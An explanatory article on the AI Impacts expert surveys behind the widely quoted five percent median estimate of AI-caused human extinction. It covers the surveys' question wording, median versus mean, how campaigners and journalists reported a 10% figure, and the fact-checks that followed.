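# How the Press, Critics and the Public Have Read AI Researchers' Five Percent Extinction Estimates

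## The surveys and the questions behind the five percent figure

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey in which AI researchers estimate how fast the technology will advance and how it will affect the world. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Many of its questions concern dates, such as the year by which a machine could fold laundry or write a bestselling novel. A few concern catastrophe, and these produced by far the best-known result, a median estimate of five percent for the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something about as bad.

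Some journalists and campaigners quote the five percent figure as a warning. Others take it as a sign that most experts are unworried, and some critics think it means very little. People informally call this kind of estimate p(doom), meaning one person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. The figure comes from a few specifically worded questions, and much of the later argument is about that wording and who answered.

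### Who ran the surveys and who answered

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led all four waves of the survey, and the method has changed little. The team picks leading publication venues, collects the names of people who recently published there, and emails them. The venues are mostly conferences, because most research in machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from data, appears at conferences rather than in journals. Authorship is the only requirement for taking part, so respondents don't have to show any skill at forecasting, and a first-time author's answers count as much as a famous professor's.

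In 2016 and 2022 the team invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's most prestigious conferences. The 2016 wave was the smallest. That year 167 people answered the question on how much society should prioritise safety research, compared with 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023. The 2022 wave ran from June to early August. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the main paper on the 2022 and 2023 waves. It reports that 738 people took part in 2022, 17% of those contacted, and that 536 of them finished the survey.

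For the 2023 survey, the team added authors from the ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI conferences and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. AI Impacts' project page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), describes the recruitment. The team found addresses for 20,066 authors, 92% of those on its list. In a pilot, it offered payment to 1,003 randomly chosen authors and nothing to another 1,003. Payment raised the response rate, so the team offered every participant $50. After 1,607 emails bounced, 18,459 working addresses remained, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, which gives the 15% response rate. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

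If the 85% of recipients who did not respond hold different views from those who did, the results suffer from non-response bias, and critics and defenders of the survey disagree about how much. However, the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so recipients had little basis for deciding whether to respond according to their views on it.

Going from two venues to six does not seem to have spoiled comparisons between the waves. Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original conferences, held opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

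### What a median is

A median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so half the respondents gave that number or less and half gave that number or more. A mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%, their median is 5% and their mean is 15.2%. If the most worried researcher moves from 60% to 90%, the mean rises to 21.2% but the median stays at 5%.

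The real answers are lopsided in the same way. A few very high ones pull up the mean, so the most general question about extinction in the 2023 survey has a median answer of 5% but a mean of 16.2%. The "five percent" in almost every report is a median.

The five percent figure is the median, the point that splits the researchers' answers in half. It does not mean that five percent of researchers expect extinction, or that researchers agree on five percent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, went back to the 2023 answers to that general question and found that the middle 90% of them ranged from 0% to 70%.

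### The outcome question

The oldest source of the figure is a survey question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. The survey defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." It asked respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. It also asked them to think about feasibility rather than adoption, so machines that could do every job would count even if nobody used them.

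This is a very high bar, but for this question AI Impacts told respondents to assume "that HLMI will at some point exist". It then asked how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". Respondents split 100% among five outcomes: "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as its example; good on balance; roughly neutral; bad on balance; and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

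In 2023 the medians, from the best outcome to the worst, were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, the last of which is the five percent figure. Each respondent's five numbers had to total 100%, but the medians total 75% because AI Impacts took the median for each outcome separately, and medians taken that way need not add up to 100%.

Because the question assumes that HLMI will exist, its answers give the chance of a terrible outcome only if that happens. This may not matter much for most respondents, since their combined forecast in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047, but it matters a lot for those who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance of ever existing, puts 10% on extinction if it does, and sees no such danger in lesser systems would answer at least 10% to this question, but should answer 5% if asked simply for the chance that AI causes extinction.

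### The extinction question and its three variants

The phrase "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" leaves unclear how bad an outcome must be to qualify. Grace (2022) wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, her first report on the 2022 wave, that the levels of badness "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", and that she had therefore added two questions naming extinction outright. A further version followed in 2023.

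All three versions of the question begin with "What probability do you put on" and describe the catastrophe as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the stated cause and in whether there is a time limit.

| Variant | Cause named in the question | Time limit | First asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | none | 2022 |
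| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 2022 |
| Hundred-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 2023 |

None of the three questions requires respondents to assume HLMI, so their answers can account for both the chance that AI progress stalls and the chance that systems well short of HLMI cause disasters.

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent a single variant. In 2023, the general variant received 1,321 answers, the control variant 661 and the hundred-year variant 655. The last figure is low for a survey of 2,778 people because most participants were assigned a different variant, not because they refused to answer. Together, the three variants drew answers from 2,637 people, or 95% of participants. The outcome question went to the whole sample and drew 2,704 answers, or 97%. Nearly every participant in 2023 therefore gave two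 estimates of something like extinction, one through the outcome question and one through their assigned variant.

Random assignment keeps the survey short, since each person answers only a fraction of the questions, and it lets the team test whether wording matters. Groups chosen at random from the same pool should hold similar opinions, so if their answers differ, the likely reasons are wording and chance, and chance matters less as the groups grow. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace correctly says that a randomly chosen subgroup gives an unbiased picture of all the respondents. But small subgroups give less precise estimates, and the 2022 subgroups were small. Only 149 people answered the general variant that year and 162 the control variant, together about two-fifths of the sample.

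### The medians, wave by wave

The table below gives the median for each question, with the number of answers in brackets for the two later waves.

| Wave | Outcome question ("extremely bad") | General variant | Control variant | Hundred-year variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| 2022 | 5% (559) | 5% (149) | 10% (162) | not asked |
| 2023 | 5% (2,704) | 5% (1,321) | 10% (661) | 5% (655) |

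People speak of a stable five percent because of the left-hand column. The median for the worst outcome did not change over seven years, while the sample grew several times over and ChatGPT appeared. The median for the best outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later waves, so researchers had become less hopeful about the best outcome but, by this measure, no more fearful of the worst.

The control variant's column is odd because its median is twice as high as the median for extinction from AI in general, even though extinction through a failure to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two variants, so no respondent contradicted themselves. In 2022 Grace suggested that this difference in respondents might be the whole explanation, because the median was so close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

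Chance is a less likely explanation after the 2023 survey, in which a much larger sample produced the same ordering. But Grace's remark about the divide still holds, and the doubling exaggerates the difference. People asked for a probability tend to give round numbers, and few answers fall between 5% and 10%. In 2023, 47% of those who saw the general variant answered 10% or more, compared with 51% of those who saw the control variant. Only the second share is over half, so a gap of four percentage points produced medians of 5% and 10%. The control wording probably does draw somewhat higher answers, perhaps because a disaster with a stated cause is easier to picture. But the doubled median does not show that researchers think extinction from loss of control is twice as likely as extinction from all AI causes together, which would make no sense.

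As Grace notes in the FAQ, anyone who answers 5% to the hundred-year variant must put at least 5% on catastrophe at any time. Losing control is only one route to catastrophe, so a person's answer to the control variant also sets a minimum for their overall estimate. On this reasoning, the median researcher in the sample puts the general risk at 5% or more, whichever variant one starts from, so "at least five percent" is a fair summary of the extinction question and slightly better than "five percent".

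Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported a lower number in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In 2019 they sent a survey to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, the same two conferences that supplied the early ESPAI samples, and 524 took part. Their question offered the same five outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. The median for "extremely good" was 20%, just as in the 2016 ESPAI. Grace, who mentioned the 2% when she released the 2022 results, described the question as similar but not identical. Whatever the reason for the difference, the five percent figure has been steady only within AI Impacts' own series, since a survey of nearly the same population, taken between two of its waves, produced a median less than half as high.

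### What "extinction" stands for

None of the questions asked about human extinction alone, though headlines usually attach the five percent to it. In the outcome question, extinction is an example ("e.g.") of an extremely bad result, so a respondent could have had some other calamity in mind. The extinction question pairs extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment, in which people are still alive but have lost any real say over what happens to them and can never regain it.

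AI Impacts chose the broader category on purpose. Grace writes in the FAQ that the team wanted to capture scenarios that amount to the end of humanity, not only those in which everyone dies. That is a sensible thing to measure, but the answers do not show how each respondent divided the probability between extinction and disempowerment. They give only an upper limit for extinction alone. Extinction cannot be more likely than "extinction or disempowerment", so if the people who saw the general variant had been asked only about literal extinction, and had answered consistently, their median would have been 5% or lower. How much lower is unknown, though Grace sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of what respondents had in mind.

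In the 2023 survey, the median AI researcher who answered put at least a five percent chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Editors tend to shorten this result.

### Publication and the 2024 wave

The results of the 2023 survey circulated as a preprint, before peer review, from January 2024. The reviewed version appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. The same journal had published the 2016 survey in 2018, so independent reviewers have now examined the method twice. They can vouch that the team ran and reported the survey competently, but not that the forecasts are accurate. Grace and colleagues warn that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

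The results of the 2024 wave have been slow to come out. On 30 July 2025, Grace wrote that they "should be out soon", replying to AlexChalk's (2025) forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. Three months later the FAQ still listed them as "coming soon". In May 2026 the FAQ was the newest post on the AI Impacts blog, with no 2024 medians after it, and in November 2026 Kauk still used the 2023 answers when he compared researchers with AI systems. The medians in the table are therefore opinions that researchers gave in October 2023 or earlier, before three more years of rapid progress in the field.

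Other surveys of researchers have appeared since. Sandle (2026) reported on a new one in November 2026 in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. This finding concerns what researchers want done and cannot be converted into a probability of extinction.

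## How one set of answers supports opposite headlines

An editor with room for one number from the 2023 survey can choose from several that sound very different. The table gives three summaries of the answers to each question about catastrophe.

| Question (2023) | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome question ("extremely bad") | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Hundred-year variant | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
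| General variant | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control variant | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

These figures are all correct, and all come from Grace and colleagues. The same paper reports that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, so the survey supports an optimistic headline as easily as a grim one.

Scholars also have to choose which figure to cite. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, cites the 2023 survey for "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". The review gives the right number for the hundred-year variant and correctly labels it as a mean, but leaves out the part of the question about disempowerment. At least half of the respondents to that variant answered 5% or less.

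### Twenty invented answers

A small made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose twenty researchers give these chances of an AI catastrophe, in percent:

0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 15, 20, 30, 50, 60, 90

The median of the 20 answers is halfway between the tenth and eleventh, which are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 317, so the mean is 317 ÷ 20, or 15.85%. Nine people (45%) answered 10% or more, and twelve (60%) answered 5% or more. The real answers to the general variant are similar, with a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2% and 47% of people answering 10% or more.

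An alarmed editor could run these twenty answers under the headline "Nearly half of researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of AI catastrophe". A calmer editor could print "Most researchers put the risk of AI catastrophe at 5% or less", which is true of eleven of the twenty. A headline saying that most put the risk at 5% or more would also be true, because the three people who said exactly 5% count in both groups. The real survey can be reported in opposite ways too, because whenever a median is 5%, at least half the answers are 5% or lower and at least half are 5% or higher.

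The mean would make the scariest headline, something like "Average researcher sees 16% chance of AI catastrophe". That figure is calculated correctly, but fifteen of the twenty researchers gave a lower one. The three who answered 50, 60 and 90 account for 200 of the 317 percentage points in the total. The mean of the other seventeen answers is about 7%.

The mean is still an acceptable summary. It uses everything people said, whereas the median ignores how far above 5% the high answers lie, which throws away a lot of information for someone who wants a single probability for the whole group. Adamczewski (2024) faced the same choice when he reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, though his report covers only the questions about timing and so contains no new extinction figures. He picked the median because it was mathematically convenient, but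 he called the mean "a reasonable option" and described his confidence that the median was an improvement as "very low".

Adamczewski also found that the mean lies above the median when most people give an event a low probability, and below it when most people give a high one. This is almost inevitable, because nobody can answer less than 0%, so a person who disagrees with a low consensus has far more room to go higher than lower. A mean well above the median is therefore not, by itself, a sign that researchers are secretly frightened. Answers about the best outcome are skewed in the same way, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%.

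### Why the median jumps

If two of the three fives in the example become tens, the tenth and eleventh answers are both 10, so the median doubles from 5% to 10%. The mean rises only from 15.85% to 16.35%. If instead two of the people who said 0 had said 5, the mean would have risen by the same half a percentage point, but the median would have stayed at 5%, because a median shifts only when answers cross the middle of the list.

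The jump is so large because people like round numbers. Nobody in the example said 6, 7, 8 or 9, so the median could take almost no values between 5 and 10. (If only one of the fives had changed, the middle two answers would have been 5 and 10, and the median 7.5.) If people had answered to the nearest tenth of a percent, the median would have risen gradually.

The real data have the same gap. On the outcome question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad result and 38% gave at least 10%. About a fifth of the answers were therefore at 5% or a little above, and most of those were presumably exactly 5%. Around 42% of the answers were below 5%, so the median would have changed noticeably only if another 8% of respondents had dropped below 5%, or another 12% had moved up to 10% or more. The median was much less stable in the general variant, where 47% of people already gave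 10% or more. If three or four more respondents in every hundred had raised their answers to 10%, the median would have doubled from 5% to 10%.

Round numbers also make the difference between "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" important. In the invented example, 45% of people gave at least 10%, but only 30% gave more. Grace and colleagues mix up the two. They write in their results that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave "a greater than 10% chance", but in their abstract they write "at least" 10%. The abstract must be right, because if 51% of people had answered above 10% on the control variant, its median would have been above 10% too.

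### Why the narrower question scored higher

The control variant has the highest figure in every column of the table, although it covers only one kind of AI catastrophe. Its median is double that of the general variant, but its lead in the other two columns is modest.

Grace suggested in 2022 that this might be only because different people answered the two questions and the median was so close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The twenty invented answers show that a small difference between the groups would be enough. Two groups of twenty could have medians of 5% and 10% if their answers were identical except that two people said 5% in the first group and 10% in the second.

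AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the results page for that wave, mentions the same possibility and adds another, the representativeness heuristic, which is the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches a mental picture. A flood caused by a bursting dam can feel likelier than a flood of any kind because the dam gives people a story to picture, even though every flood caused by a bursting dam is also a flood. Similarly, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" gives people a story that "future AI advances" does not.

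The means help to decide between these explanations, because a mean changes little when a few people answer 10% instead of 5%. In 2022 the mean was 15.7% for the general variant and 20.5% for the control variant. The answers were so spread out, and the groups so small, that random assignment alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in twelve, so noise was a plausible explanation. In 2023 the means were 16.2% and 19.4%, from more than six times as many people, and chance would produce a gap of that size less than one time in a hundred.

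The wording probably pushes answers up by about three percentage points on average, an increase of a fifth rather than a doubling. Grace's explanation accounts well for why the medians look so far apart, but probably not for the whole difference between the two groups.

### Optimists who answer five percent

Two-thirds of the survey's respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues found that 48.4% of these net optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

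About 68% of respondents were optimists, meaning they thought good outcomes likelier than bad, and about 48% of those optimists saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. Optimists who saw that chance therefore made up about 33% of all respondents (0.683 × 0.484). Altogether, 57.8% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance, so more than half of that group were optimists. The headlines "Most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe" and "Two-thirds of AI researchers think good outcomes likelier than bad" to a large extent describe the same people.

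A respondent can consistently expect a good outcome and still give some probability to disaster. For example, someone might put 35% on an extremely good outcome, 30% on a good one, 20% on a neutral one, 10% on a bad one and 5% on an extremely bad one. That person gives a 65% chance that things will go well, and their 5% for an extremely bad outcome matches the median answer. Likewise, 58.6% of the net pessimists gave at least 5% to an extremely good outcome. Across the whole sample, 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

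If 68.3% of AI researchers are optimists, the remaining 31.7% includes both pessimists and people who gave good and bad outcomes equal chances. An editor who reported that nearly a third are pessimists would therefore be wrong.

A person's answer also doesn't show how they feel about the risk. Two researchers might both answer 5%, though one lies awake over it and the other thinks the risk is acceptable if AI could cure most diseases. Their answers count the same toward the median and the mean.

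### What else disappears into the median

A median doesn't show how much respondents disagree. In the invented example, the median would still be 5% if all twenty researchers had answered 5% instead of giving answers from 0 to 90%. Respondents in this survey disagreed widely. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points on the general variant, probably from 1% to 20% since people favor round numbers, and 29 points on the control variant. Answers to the outcome question were lower, but one respondent in ten still gave an extremely bad result at least a 25% chance.

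AI Impacts reported that in the 2022 survey, 25% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero and 48% put it at 10% or more. Only 27% gave an answer in between, including everyone who said 5%. The 5% median was accurate, but nearly three-quarters of respondents gave either zero or at least double that figure.

It isn't clear what the zeros mean. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace says she wouldn't be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent. She adds, correctly, that this doesn't affect the median and barely affects the mean. Replacing the three zeros in the invented example with 0.1% leaves the median unchanged and raises the mean by less than 0.02 percentage points.

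Some forecasters prefer to pool opinions with the geometric mean of odds, which Adamczewski discusses. It is much more sensitive than the ordinary mean to differences between very low answers. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9 and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. To pool two people's answers, the method multiplies their odds, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability. For twenty people, it takes the twentieth root. Answers of 1% and 10% pool to about 3.2%, while answers of 0.1% and 10% pool to about 1%. The ordinary means of the two pairs are nearly the same, at 5.5% and 5.05%.

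A single answer of exactly 0% makes the pooled figure zero, whatever the other answers are, so someone has to decide what probability the zeros stand for. The pooled figure in the invented example is 5% if the three zeros mean one in a thousand, and 1.8% if they mean one in a million. Adamczewski found so many answers of 0% and 100% to the timing questions that he couldn't use the method as it stands, and he thought replacing them was too subjective for a headline result. For extinction, the same choice could put the researchers' collective estimate at 5% or well under half of that, and nobody asked the respondents what they meant by 0%.

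The median can also stay the same when other measures change. Between 2022 and 2023 the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, but the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of people giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Either "Researchers' fears unchanged since 2016" or "Researchers' fears drop by a third in a year" would have been a true headline in January 2024, the first judging by the median and the second by the mean. Grace and colleagues say that the probability placed on extreme outcomes, good or bad, fell slightly. That understates the change for bad outcomes, since the mean for the best outcome fell only from 24% to 23%. But the mean for the general extinction variant rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%, so it would be rash to conclude that researchers had calmed down.

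Dividing the sample by seniority gives writers a similar choice. AI Impacts lists the share of each group that gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That share was 57.8% for all respondents, 59% for researchers with over 1,000 citations, and 48% for those with twenty or more years in their field. Because 48% is less than half, the median estimate in the most experienced group must have been below 5%. One writer could report that well-cited researchers are a little more worried than the rest, and another that the most experienced researchers put the risk below 5%. The share seems to fall fairly steadily with experience, from 54.4% after five years to 51.4% after ten and 48% after twenty. The decline is gentle, but the share starts so close to half that a small drop is enough to move the median below 5%.

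### Reporting more than one number

Adamczewski doubts that publishing several results side by side leads readers to weigh them all. He argues that a single figure will spread anyway, and that offering a choice often makes it easier for people to pick the one that suits what they already believe. He had some evidence from the survey's timing questions. The date for a 50% chance of full automation was 2047 when researchers were asked about all tasks and 2116 when they were asked about all occupations. Of twenty papers he looked at that cited the 2023 results, six gave only the forecast for tasks, one gave both forecasts, and the rest gave neither.

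This small sample doesn't show why the writers chose as they did. But it suggests that academic authors also tend to report one result and omit the other, even though they have far more space than headline writers.

For the dates, he recommended merging the two sets of answers into one estimate. Merging would help less with extinction, where much of the confusion comes from different summaries of the same answers rather than from different questions. His other main recommendation, in which he had "very high" confidence, suits extinction better. It is to report the range covered by the middle half of respondents, although he accepts that this is sometimes too much detail and offers shorter wordings without it. For the general variant in 2023, the results could be reported as follows: the median researcher put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%, while about a quarter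 put it at 1% or less and about a quarter at 20% or more.

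## The claim that half of AI researchers see a ten percent risk

Many people first heard of the 2022 survey in the spring of 2023, through a claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The 10% was the median for the control variant, which asked only about catastrophe caused by losing control of AI. The general variant and the outcome question both had medians of 5%.

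The survey team published both the 5% and the 10% medians. When Grace announced the results in August 2022, she gave them together as "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%". The AI Impacts results page opens with a summary that gives the 5% median for an extremely bad outcome. The control variant, with its 10% median, appears much further down, directly below the general variant and its 5%, so anyone who copied the 10% from that page could also see the lower number.

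A median of 10% supports the word "half". The control variant drew 162 answers, so the median is midway between the 81st and 82nd lowest, and at least 81 people must have answered 10% or more. The actual number was almost certainly higher. It could be exactly 81 only if the 81st answer was below 10% and the 82nd above it, which would mean that nobody answered 10%, a very popular round number.

### From a survey question to a slogan

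Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns about the harms of technology. Both appeared in debates about social media before turning to AI. In an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris recalled that in January 2023 the two had interviewed "the top 100 people in AI at that time". They turned the interviews into a talk, *The AI Dilemma*, and gave it in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

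Harris brought up the survey near the start of the talk, saying the statistic had surprised him. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he told the audience that half of AI researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of human extinction "from our inability to control AI". He repeated this and compared AI to a plane whose engineers gave similar odds of a crash. A few minutes later, Raskin said that an AI takeover in which everyone dies was a real concern but not what they had come to talk about. Most of the talk was about companies releasing chatbots too quickly, so the extinction figure served mainly to show how high the stakes were.

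The recording came out as a podcast on 24 March 2023. The episode's page, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), lists the claim first among its "major takeaways".

The same day, the *New York Times* published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), an essay by Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They opened with the plane, then described the survey's respondents as "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". They wrote that half of those surveyed had given odds of 10 percent or more that "future A.I. systems" would wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently.

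NBC anchor Lester Holt interviewed Harris and Raskin that month and worded the result more carefully. According to *Video Link*, a transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum, Holt told viewers that nearly half of the researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This matches the outcome question, on which 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. Raskin then made the plane comparison, saying "50%" instead of "nearly half".

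A month later, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, made the claim twice in *Time*. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) compared AI to an approaching asteroid and wrote that a recent survey had shown "half of AI researchers" giving AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Further down, he wrote "half of all AI researchers" and mentioned the survey only in the link.

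The table compares these versions with the question behind the 10% figure.

| Version | Who holds the view | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control variant (2022) | half of 162 conference authors | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Harris's talk | half of AI researchers | inability to control AI | extinction |
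| Harari and colleagues | half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" | "future A.I. systems" | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Holt on NBC | nearly half of the AI researchers surveyed | AI | "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction" |
| Tegmark | half of AI researchers | AI | extinction |

Harris's talk included the cause named in the question but left out disempowerment, while the *Times* essay included disempowerment but left out the cause. Tegmark left out both. None of the three mentioned the 5% median, and neither did Holt.

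### Checking the essay against the data

The essay is the easiest version to check because it gives the most detail about the survey. Its figure of "over 700" is correct for the whole survey, which had 738 participants. But a reader would conclude that about 370 people gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of 10% or more, when the result came from a question that only 162 people answered. Another 149 answered the general variant, and the remaining 427 answered neither.

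The phrase "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" misdescribes the sample. AI Impacts took everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, regardless of where they worked, and randomly divided them between its own survey and another team's. Some participants did work at large companies, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a senior researcher at Google, whom AI Impacts thanks by name. But many authors at these conferences are university staff or students who have never worked for a leading AI company. "Top" is a fairer description of the conferences than of everyone who has published at them.

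A more charitable reading is that the sentence describes two groups, top academics and company researchers. That is closer to the truth, but it still suggests that someone chose the participants for their standing.

The essay's least noticeable mistake was to describe one question and give the result of another. Harari and colleagues wrote about extinction or disempowerment "from future A.I. systems" and did not mention losing control. That is almost the same as the general variant, which was about "future AI advances". The median for that variant, the 75th of its 149 answers, was 5%, so at most 74 people, just under half, can have answered 10% or more.

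"Just under half" is close to "half", and the outcome question gives the essay's claim more support. In 2022, 559 people answered it, more than three times as many as answered the control variant, and 48% of them, about 268 people, gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. A correct version of the essay's sentence would have been clumsier but almost as alarming. Harari and colleagues could have written that nearly half of the machine-learning researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if machines came to outperform people at every task.

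Omitting the 5% median is a more serious fault than the rounding. A reader of the essay would naturally take 10% as the typical researcher's estimate, but the median was 5% on two of the survey's three questions about catastrophe. The essay also left out that a quarter of those who answered the outcome question put the chance at zero.

### The fact-checks

According to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023), the technology journalist Kara Swisher interviewed Harris after the talk and pointed out that the statistic came from a survey that had not been peer reviewed, and from a single question with "around 150 responses". Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey." When the essay came out a few weeks later, it put the number of people in the survey at over 700 and cited no other survey.

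The essay quickly drew criticism, including from Noah Giansiracusa, a professor who writes about AI risks and called the plane analogy "wildly misleading". Other prominent writers shared the essay approvingly. The Daily Beast exaggerates when it says the essay "revolved around" the survey. The survey takes up two sentences after the opening image, and most of the essay is about what happens to human culture when machines master language.

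In a blog post, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, checked the claim against the number of survey responses and wrote that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher". She was not convinced that the survey supported such a broad statement about the field.

In late April 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology, quoted Mitchell's figure in the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. After going through the survey's public data file, she called the claim false. She thought it "quite a stretch" to present 81 people, some of them students, as half of a field with hundreds of thousands of researchers. She also criticised Harris for promoting the talk on Twitter with a picture of a crashed plane and the words "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES".

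The figure of 81 makes the survey sound weaker than it is. Pollsters routinely describe whole countries on the strength of a thousand interviews, and a poll's reliability depends on how they chose the people and how many they chose in total. Here the total was 162, and 81 is half of it. Even if all 162 had answered 10% or more, which would have been an overwhelming result, critics could still have complained of "only 162 people".

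Weiss-Blatt's objection about which researchers the survey covered is stronger, although she describes them as people who attended the two conferences, when AI Impacts contacted authors. Even a perfect survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors would not show what "all AI researchers" think, because many people in the field publish elsewhere or not at all. Tegmark's second sentence, about "half of all AI researchers", therefore goes well beyond what the survey could have established.

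She also objected that the question set no time limit. The following year, AI Impacts included a hundred-year variant, and 41% of those respondents answered 10% or more, compared with 47% for the general variant. Leaving the date open may have raised the answers a little, but it doesn't explain most of the answers of 10% or more.

The Swedish writer Mathias Sundin published the best-known rebuttal on 9 May, according to *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023), an entry on the link-collecting site Upcarta. Sundin called the claim a factoid, meaning an invented or assumed statement presented as fact. He wrote that it had been spreading since the end of 2022, so Harris and Raskin did not start it, although they gave it a much larger audience. The next day Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, recommended the article as "worth reading".

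### Was the response rate four percent?

Sundin's most striking number, a response rate of 4%, counts only the 162 researchers who answered the control variant, out of about 4,271 whom AI Impacts contacted. The arithmetic is right (3.8%), but a response rate usually means the share of people invited who take part, which was 17%.

The 4% is the product of two percentages. About 17% of the people contacted took part, and about 22% of those answered the control variant, which gives 3.8%. The 17% is low because most researchers ignored or declined the invitation, whereas the 22% mostly reflects random assignment. AI Impacts says in its methods FAQ that it sent most questions to only 5% to 50% of respondents.

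If AI Impacts had shown the control variant to everyone, the same researchers would have given between 536 answers, the number of people who finished the survey, and 738. The response rate by Sundin's method would then have been between 13% and 17%, though nobody would have been more willing to answer. The method gives an equally odd result for the larger 2023 survey. That year 661 of the 18,459 people with working addresses answered the control variant, or 3.6%, which would make the response rate slightly lower than in 2022 despite four times as many answers.

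The Daily Beast made a similar argument with a slightly different number, reporting that only 3% of the experts contacted, and 20% of the respondents, "answered the question at all". Those percentages fit the 149 people who answered the general variant, which had the 5% median. The critics were therefore using a figure from that variant to attack a claim based on the other variant. The words "at all" also suggest that the remaining participants saw the question and skipped it.

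A few people may have skipped the question. In 2023, according to the FAQ, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and the most-skipped question was answered by 90%. In the 2022 survey, 202 of the 738 participants (27%) left before the end, compared with about 5% in 2023. Random assignment therefore explains most of the drop from 738 to 162, and people leaving early explains some of it.

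Early departures could inflate the result if the people who left were less worried than those who stayed. Suppose that half of the 536 people who finished would have answered 10% or more to the control variant, and that all 202 who left would have answered less. The second assumption is extreme, since people abandon surveys for many reasons, but the share at 10% or more among all 738 participants would still be 36% (268 ÷ 738).

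### How precise is a result from 162 people?

Small samples do have a cost, and it can be calculated. Suppose that exactly half of a large group would answer 10% or more, and that a surveyor picks 162 of them at random. Luck will make the share in the sample a little higher or lower than half. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which for a share *p* and a sample of *n* people is

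√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 162) ≈ 0.039

or 3.9 percentage points. About 95% of random samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, so the margin of error is 1.96 × 3.9, or roughly 8 points either way. A result of 50% is therefore compatible with a true share anywhere from about 42% to 58%.

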